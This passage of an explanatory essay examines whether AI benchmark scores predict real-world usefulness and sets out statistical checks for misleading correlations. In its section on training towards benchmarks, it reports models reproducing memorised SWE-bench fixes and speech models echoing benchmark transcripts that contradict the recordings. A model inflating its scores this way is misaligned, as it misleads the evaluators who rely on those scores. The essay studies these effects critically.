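A correlation across METR's five models would be weak evidence. Both rates generally rose with newer models, so release date alone could produce a high correlation. The correlation would also miss some differences between models. For example, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

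The gap appeared in all three projects, so it doesn't depend on how METR grouped the results. The trend is less certain. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release. In one project, acceptance improved faster than the pass rate.

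METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

METR links the gap to a trial from early 2025, in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a fairly high score didn't guarantee a time saving. But one trial can't show whether higher scores go with larger savings, and AI tools have changed a great deal since then.

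### How often do high scores fail to help?

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, while the effects that matter most depend on how people use that output. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) goes further and claims that systems with strong benchmark results "often fail to deliver reliable real-world utility". It supports this with 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law.

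Some of the cases are convincing, such as that of an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. It predicted costs well, but Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the bias, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

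But the collection can't show how often high-scoring systems fail to help. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose the cases, and they include no comparison group of systems that scored well and proved useful. They name the measure each system did well on but usually omit its score, so nobody could calculate a correlation from their table. They also give the total number of cases as 28, 25 or 24 in different places.

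Several cases also have little to do with generative AI, the subject of the paper. They include heart monitors with frequent false alarms, a score for the risk of reoffending and a system for screening tenants. In other cases, the harm is a prediction. The authors cite research showing that people remember more when they have to recall material themselves, and infer that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. They also object that researchers rarely measure whether students who use tutoring software can apply what they learned elsewhere, which leaves open whether they can.

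Mondal and Bhardwaj consider the objection that the field simply needs better benchmarks. They agree that harder tests are useful, but argue that making a test harder doesn't make cost a measure of health or make fluent writing correct. They also accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking capabilities when little is at stake. Where the consequences are serious, they call good benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of usefulness. Their better cases show that it isn't sufficient, but can't show that it is necessary because none of them involve systems with poor scores.

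## Where does the comparison with streets fail?

Benchmark scores are usually averages, so the size effect is less often a problem in AI reports than in studies of streets. But most of the other differences between streets and benchmarks make a misleading correlation more likely or harder to detect.

### Totals and rates

Tweet counts add up along a street, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%, however many items a category contains. The size effect can therefore distort only reports that use totals, such as tasks solved, hours saved or conversations counted.

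The UK government's *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* (2025) gives both a rate and a total for the time saved by Microsoft's AI assistant in a National Health Service trial. The rate is 43 minutes per person per day, and the total is up to 400,000 hours a month. The total includes 83,333 hours for note-taking, which is exactly five minutes for each of a million meetings. If an analyst calculated each hospital's savings by multiplying its number of meetings by five minutes, the number of meetings would predict the hours saved with an R² of 1, even if the assistant worked far better in some hospitals than in others.

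When NHS England announced that 505,000 staff would get the assistant, it put the potential saving at "millions of hours" a month, with the rate still at 43 minutes.

Usage counts have the same weakness. Anthropic (2026), in its January Economic Index report, ranks India second to the United States in total use of Claude.ai. But in the September 2025 edition, India's use was only 0.27 times what its working-age population would predict, while Singapore's was 4.6 times. Anthropic avoids most of the size effect by dividing each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population.

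### Items without outcomes

Each London segment has its own tweet count, so Ma and colleagues could calculate the per-unit correlation, which was close to zero. A benchmark item seldom has a real-world outcome of its own. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its problems from bugs that programmers have already fixed. One problem asks the model to stop Django, a tool for building websites, from searching its database when a user gives no username. Django's developers have their own fix, so they have no reason to install the model's, and it won't save anyone time.

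The per-unit correlation is then undefined rather than low. Readers of the London study can compare the R² before and after summing, but AI reports often give only the group-level figure, so their readers can't tell whether grouping raised it. The relation between single items and single jobs could be strong, weak or absent.

Researchers can sometimes create the missing outcomes, as when software maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes, but this takes a lot of expert time. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Such a comparison need not cover single items. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% evaluated technical performance and 30% included human-centred evaluation, but only 15% did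 both.

### Selected tasks

London's street segments cover the whole network, so the citywide correlation isn't an estimate from a sample of streets. The four areas that the researchers chose for their high number of tweets don't have this advantage.

Benchmark items are selected from a much larger set of possible tasks that nobody has listed. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

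A correlation may therefore hold for the selected tasks but not for others. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. Even if its scores closely tracked how much time models saved on such fixes, they might be a poor guide to how much time models would save on designing a new system.

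*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to job families. Programming dominated. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers. Wang and colleagues think benchmark developers favour work that is easy to describe and check. If models are also more useful for work that is easy to check, the benchmarks leave out many of the tasks for which high-scoring models are least useful.

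Selection also affects the outcomes, because users choose which tasks to give a model. In Anthropic's January report, Claude's success rate on single requests sent from customers' own software fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, a fitted line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on METR's fixed set of tasks, the figure was 2 hours. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Claude itself judged the success of the requests and chats and estimated how long they would take a person. But Anthropic also points out that users may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, and that they can correct mistakes during a chat.

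This can hide a real improvement. Suppose people give an older model one-hour jobs and a newer one four-hour jobs, and both succeed 65% of the time. The newer model is more useful, but benchmark scores would appear unrelated to success at work.

### Groups that need matching

Researchers group segments into streets by physical continuity, although they still have to choose a rule for joining them. They then use the same streets for both the scores and the tweets.

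Task families depend more on judgement, and their names can be misleading. Desai and colleagues examined DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, race and education. Its results correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks. This may be because models that have learned more about real inequality make more unequal predictions. An average over "bias" benchmarks would therefore partly reflect knowledge.

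*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar problem with tests of common sense. Across 23 models, the scores predicted performance on some language tasks much better than on others, and the pattern rarely matched the subdomains implied by the benchmarks' labels. Repaired versions of the benchmarks did not systematically predict performance on those tasks any better. An analyst who used the labels to match scores to outcomes could easily match them incorrectly.

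To compare scores with outcomes at work, somebody also has to decide which benchmark tasks belong with which jobs. Wang and colleagues used a language model, which found no valid job family for about 9% of the examples. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 91% of the time, which is good but leaves room for dispute. The method also lets one task count towards several families, whereas a street segment belongs to only one street. If the same result enters two averages, those averages are no longer independent.

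Random matching errors usually make the groups look more alike and weaken the correlation, but consistent errors can strengthen it. Suppose a classifier assigns all programming to software jobs, even when an accountant is writing a program for a spreadsheet. If models are good at programming and people often use them for it, the high scores and heavy use will all be counted under software jobs, and accounting's scores and use will both look lower than they are.

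### Few categories

London has 29,609 natural streets, while the benchmarks in the study by Wang and colleagues together covered 56.5% of the categories, which corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families. With 13 independent points, unrelated measures would give an R² above 0.3 about 5% of the time. Neighbouring streets aren't fully independent either, but there are so many of them that chance is a far smaller concern.

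Finer categories would give more data points but fewer tasks in each. Wang and colleagues list 743 occupations that involve computer use. If their 19,179 mapped examples were spread evenly, each occupation would have about 26, but the spread is very uneven, and legal work as a whole has fewer than 60. With fewer than 60 examples, a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points, so noise can easily hide real differences between small categories.

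Using models as the units doesn't necessarily solve this. The 23 models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* come from only six families, and Hardy and colleagues warn that related models aren't independent cases.

### Training towards the benchmark

AI developers have strong reasons to raise their models' benchmark scores, whereas nobody rebuilds a street to improve its closeness score in a study. Models may also learn benchmark answers by accident.

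The clearest documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 from an earlier benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

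OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

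This is strong evidence of exposure but not of deliberate cheating, since the code is public and developers widely train on such code. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the exposure had added or compare the scores with any outcome at work, so the weaker link to real use is an inference, though a plausible one. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If models could solve only the sound problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the answers to a few flawed problems could decide which model came first.

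OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every other task in the benchmark. The model needn't have memorised the answers to do this, because some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

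Speech recognition provides more direct evidence that a higher score can come from worse behaviour. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that many of the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even when the recording contradicted it. This raises a model's score but makes it less useful to someone who needs an accurate record of a meeting.

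Changing familiar tasks slightly is another way to detect the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that pass rates on 89 coding tasks fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points after small changes to the requirements or starting code. Training towards the original tasks could explain the drops, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

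The problem may not be equally serious everywhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared two sets of estimates of models' abilities, one from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and one from other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimised for the reported benchmarks or published scores selectively. But this comparison could miss the problem if models had also seen the unreported benchmarks during training.

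A correlation that was correct when researchers measured it can therefore stop holding. Suppose that among older models, every 10 extra points on a benchmark went with one more hour saved per week. If a new model gains 10 points by remembering published fixes, its users won't save the extra hour that the old correlation predicts.

### What carries over

Unequal groups are as common in AI data as on London's streets. Programming makes up so much of Claude's use that a total over all categories depends heavily on it.

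Conclusions can also change with the level of analysis. In its January report, Anthropic compared Claude's success rate with the years of education needed to understand users' requests. More sophisticated requests went with lower success rates across countries but higher ones across US states. The relationship among states was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic controlled for other differences. Neither result shows whether a particular person would get better answers by writing more sophisticated requests.

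Analysts also choose the benchmark families, the outcome categories and the rule that matches families to categories, so they have at least as much freedom in grouping tasks as geographers have in joining streets.

In reports that use averages, group size is a much smaller danger than in London, but selection, disputed matching, chance and training are larger ones. The most serious problem is probably that nobody has collected real-world outcomes for most benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how much the other problems matter. Anyone who doubts the London result can test it on the data that Ma and colleagues shared, but a similar test isn't possible for most benchmarks without those outcomes.

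## How can a report show that its correlation is not an artefact?

An analyst can run most of these checks on a spreadsheet with one row per task, listing the task's family, the model's result and, if measured, the outcome at work. The first checks take little effort and mainly catch the size effect. Testing whether a relation holds between single tasks takes more data.

### Seven checks, in order

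A report should begin by saying what each data point describes and how many there are. An R² across nine sectors is much weaker evidence than the same R² across 44 occupations. Benchmark names often leave out this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the scoring rule. In its example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the test, MATH-500. Stating the unit and the number of data points lets readers see when a sample is small, but not whether it was badly chosen.

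The report should give the correlation at the finest level available alongside the group-level one. A large gap between the two is a sign that the group-level figure may not hold for single tasks. The gap alone doesn't show whether the relation at the finer level is weak or the measurements are noisy. Finding out requires repeated attempts at each task and a second person to judge the outcomes. Papers often leave this information out. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, Caban found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, but he chose the papers partly to cover known problems, so the proportion may not be representative.

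If either measure is a total, the analyst should divide it by the number of units in each group and recompute R². A large fall in R² suggests that the size effect inflated the original correlation. Dividing can also create a correlation, as in Neyman's example of storks and babies, but the analyst can control for this by adding 1/(group size) as a second predictor.

The next check compares the R² for the original totals with the R² for the size-only baseline. If they are close, the scores may add very little beyond size. "Size" should mean whatever could drive the outcome, which may be the number of workers or conversations rather than the number of test tasks. This comparison can understate what the scores add if people send more jobs to a model because it does them well, since size is then partly a result of quality. The baseline is also of little use when both measures are averages.

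For the shuffling test, the analyst pools the scores of all the tasks, reassigns them at random while keeping the number of tasks in each group the same, and recomputes R². Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range to compare with the real figure. In the five-category example, where the number of tasks passed predicted hours saved with an R² of 0.96, shuffled scores give about 0.98 on average. Since shuffled scores predict hours saved as well as the real ones, the 0.96 is no evidence that the model's results matter. Hardy and colleagues also kept the number of items in each benchmark the same when they assigned leaderboard items to benchmarks at random.

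When a report correlates group averages, shuffling the units among the groups shows the range of R² that chance can produce. If the real R² is far above that range, the groups differ in a way that matters, but the test doesn't show why.

Shuffling scores only among tasks in the same group leaves every group's total and average unchanged, so the group-level R² stays the same however strong or weak the relation between single tasks is. This shuffle instead shows how much of the task-level correlation comes from differences between groups, because only that part remains on average. In Thorndike's invented city, that part is the whole correlation of 0.45 between IQ and living space.

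The analyst should also repeat the calculation for every defensible grouping and report all the results. An R² that stays between 0.5 and 0.6 is more convincing than one that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. However, groupings built from the same tasks can give similar results and still share a flaw, such as leaving out work that is hard to grade.

The last check is to recompute the correlation without the largest group, then without each of the others in turn. For correlations across models, the groups to leave out are model families. This would expose an outlier like the translation system MSLC, but it is a poor test for the size effect. The five-category example still has an R² of 0.96 without its largest category, because the remaining categories still range in size from 10 to 80 tasks.

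A correlation can pass all seven checks and still depend on leaked test answers or an unrepresentative choice of tasks, because every check reuses the same tasks.

### Slopes within and between groups

If every unit has a score and an outcome, one regression can estimate the relation within groups and the relation between them:

y = a + w·(x − x̄) + b·x̄ + u + e

Here x is a unit's score, x̄ is the average score in its group, and y is the unit's outcome. The slope is w within groups and b between groups. The constant is a, u covers whatever else is particular to the group, and e covers whatever is particular to the unit. This is a kind of multilevel model, the method that Subramanian and colleagues used on the 1930 census.

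For the sixteen made-up people in the first section, w is about −1.8 and b is 0.85. Within a group, a person whose A is one point higher has a B about 1.8 points lower on average. But a group whose average A is one point higher has an average B 0.85 points higher. An ordinary regression over all sixteen people gives a slope of about −0.1, which describes neither relation. A multilevel model that includes x but not x̄ has a similar problem, because it blends the two slopes.

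A difference between w and b isn't always real. Random error in single scores flattens w more than b. With only four groups, b is also very uncertain.

When outcomes are passes and failures, analysts usually replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses such a model to compare AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Each review contains several criticisms, so the units are criticisms and the groups are papers. The share of the variation that lies between papers is:

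share between groups = Var(u) / (Var(u) + π²/3)

The π²/3, about 3.29, is the assumed within-group variance for this kind of curve. If Var(u) were 1, about 23% of the variation would be between papers. The choice of level made no difference to the conclusion here, because the model and the researchers' comparison of paper averages both showed that AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer but were less often factually correct.

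The same kind of statistical model can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, applies it to results from 22 language models. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their success varied more from one question to another. A report that gave only the two averages would make the sets look alike, even though results on single questions are a better guide to future results for the table problems.

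### Standard errors for related items and models

A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. The usual formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If a model passes half of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points.

Now suppose the items come in 20 families of five, and the model always passes or fails a whole family. There are really only 20 independent results, so the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 11 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that covers both cases and everything in between:

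clustered SE² = usual SE² + (sum of products within families) / n²

For each pair of items in the same family, the analyst multiplies their distances from the overall average, then adds up the products, counting every pair twice. In the formula, n is the number of items. In the example, the 400 products are each 0.25, so they sum to 100. The formula gives 0.0025 + 100/10,000 = 0.0125, and the square root is again about 11 points.

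The correction can be large. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was about three times the usual one (1.34 against 0.44). On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. This is easy to do and lets readers see when thousands of questions come from a few hundred sources. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes these calculations from a table of items.

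Models from the same family need similar treatment, and if the items are related too, the analyst has to allow for both.

These methods work badly with few data points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual large-sample formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a test with 20 questions. If a model answered all 20 correctly, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. An exact 95% interval for the model's accuracy would run from about 83% to 100%.

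The sampling error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. A claim about future work needs the second kind of accuracy, which has wider intervals because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions.

Clustering corrects only the uncertainty. An R² of 0.96 that comes from group size will still be 0.96.

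### Bounds from group totals

Sometimes an analyst knows how many tasks a model passed and how many results people accepted, but not which ones. Duncan and Davis's 1953 method, which gave the possible range of illiteracy rates in New England, works here too. Suppose a model attempts 100 test tasks, each with a matching job at work:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | ? | ? | 80 |
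| Failed | ? | ? | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The top left cell must contain between 50 and 70 jobs, because people accepted 70 jobs and the model failed the test tasks for at most 20 of those. So people accepted between 62.5% and 87.5% of the jobs whose test tasks the model passed. For the jobs whose test tasks it failed, the acceptance rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The correlation between passing and acceptance could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.76.

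If X is the share of tasks passed and T is the share of jobs accepted, the limits for the passed tasks are:

lowest rate = max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X)

highest rate = min(1, T / X)

An analyst can get much tighter limits by calculating them for each family and then combining them. Suppose a model passes 95 of 100 tasks in one family, where people accept its work on 90, and 10 of 100 in another, where they accept its work on 15. The combined totals alone allow an acceptance rate of 10% to 100% for passed tasks. Calculating the limits by family narrows the range to 81% to 95% for passed tasks and gives 5% to 21% for failed ones. People must therefore have accepted a larger share of the work where the model passed. But the difference between the families could explain all of this, and the limits don't show whether passing predicts acceptance within either family.

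The method needs no assumptions, but its ranges are often wide, as Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone Ecological Inference*. They narrow the ranges by assuming that two relations have the same sign. In their study of Covid-19 vaccination, these are the gap in vaccination rates between Republicans and Democrats in the same county, and the gap between members of the same party in more and less Republican counties. With this assumption, the county data imply that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The assumption also narrowed the range for the difference between the parties by about 67%, and the range no longer included zero.

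Health records for about a million people supported the assumption, which is more data than most AI evaluators could collect. But even a small set of matched tasks and jobs could help show whether both relations have the same sign. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, instead assume that each group's rate changes linearly with the mix of groups. In real data sets that met their conditions, this assumption shortened the ranges by about 45% on average, and the shorter ranges still contained the true value more than 97% of the time.

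### Item response theory and missing results

Group averages can also mislead when models were tested on different tasks. A model tested only on easy tasks will have a higher average than an equally good model tested on hard ones.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together. A common version is:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(θ − b)))

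Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two systems. System A has an ability of 2.0 and has attempted only items with a difficulty of 1.0. System B has an ability of −0.5 and has attempted only items with a difficulty of −1.5. Ability exceeds difficulty by 1.0 in both cases, so if a is 1, both systems pass about 73% of their items, although A is far better. Results from other systems that attempted both sets of items would show that A's were harder. If no results connected the two sets, the method couldn't compare A and B reliably either.

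Kang simulated four kinds of evaluation and compared the resulting rankings with the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Simulated evaluation | Results present | Simple averages | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security software | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

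In a wider set of simulations, the figure for simple averages fell to 0.24 when 70% of the results were missing, the items differed greatly in difficulty, and which results were missing depended on that difficulty. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. So missing results distort simple averages most when they are mainly results on the hard tests.

All this evidence comes from simulations. Kang generated the results with the same formula that the method then fitted, and acknowledges that this favours the method. He also had some weak systems attempt only easy items. The simulations therefore show how averages can fail, but not how often they do. Hardy and colleagues found that some items on real leaderboards remained related even after accounting for ability, which violates an assumption of the formula.

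Kang recommends item response theory when more than 5% of results are missing or when items differ greatly in difficulty. The second condition goes beyond his evidence, because simple averages ranked systems well at every level of difficulty when no results were missing. His advice to report the rankings from both methods is sensible.

Estimated difficulties can also help an analyst check a grouping. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty labels the question writers gave and how difficult the questions were for AI models. Grouping the questions by those labels would therefore not reliably separate the ones that are easy for models from the hard ones. But if the analyst estimates difficulty from the results being correlated, the groups depend on those results.

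### Who publishes item-level results

Nearly all these methods need results for single items, which are still rarely published. Stanford's HELM project and the Open LLM Leaderboard have released some. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes OpenEval, an early effort to put such results into a common format. The archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

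One of their examples is a set of 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily fears if she is a wolf and wolves fear mice. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Models seem to have differed partly in which animals they tended to name, not only in how well they reasoned, and an average score can hide this.

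Most reports give much less detail than this. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually can't compare a score with one from another party.

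Recent standards recommend more, but concentrate on the benchmark itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, inspect test items by hand where possible, and record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is merely related to it, or predicts a later outcome. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, so it doesn't explain how to test such a prediction. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on its own draft until March 2026. The last of the draft's three stages covers analysis and reporting, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

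If items are published, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen. Supporters of item-level releases reply that outsiders need the data to detect leaks, and that evaluators could delay publication or restrict access to verified researchers.

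A compromise is to publish each result with a code for the item and its family, but without the question. Readers can then run the shuffling test, compute clustered errors and apply item response theory. They would still need the questions to discover that a test partly measures something unintended, such as a preference for wolves in a test of deduction.

Usage data are harder to release. A conversation about a legal dispute or an illness can identify the user even without a name, and data grouped into a category with only three users aren't much safer. A company with such data can run the checks itself and publish the slopes, standard errors and group sizes, but readers have to trust its calculations unless an outside auditor can repeat them.

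### Two model sentences

A report could state a relation among categories like this, with invented figures:

> Across 44 occupations, average pass rates and acceptance rates correlate at 0.60 (R² = 0.36; 95% interval for the correlation, 0.37 to 0.76).

To show that a correlation is not an artefact, the analyst needs comparable rates for every occupation and a list of occupations chosen before seeing the results. The correlation should also hold under other reasonable groupings and when any single occupation is left out. The interval around the correlation assumes that the occupations are independent, so it should be wider if many of them share the same test tasks.

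A relation among tasks needs a different sentence:

> Within the same occupation, people accepted 72% of jobs when the model had passed the matching test task and 58% when it had failed.

This requires an outcome for each matched job, preferably from people who don't know whether the model passed the test. The analyst must also compare jobs within occupations and allow for related tasks when calculating the error in the 14-point difference. If outcomes are available only as totals for each occupation, the report can give the Duncan–Davis limits but not the 72% and 58% figures.
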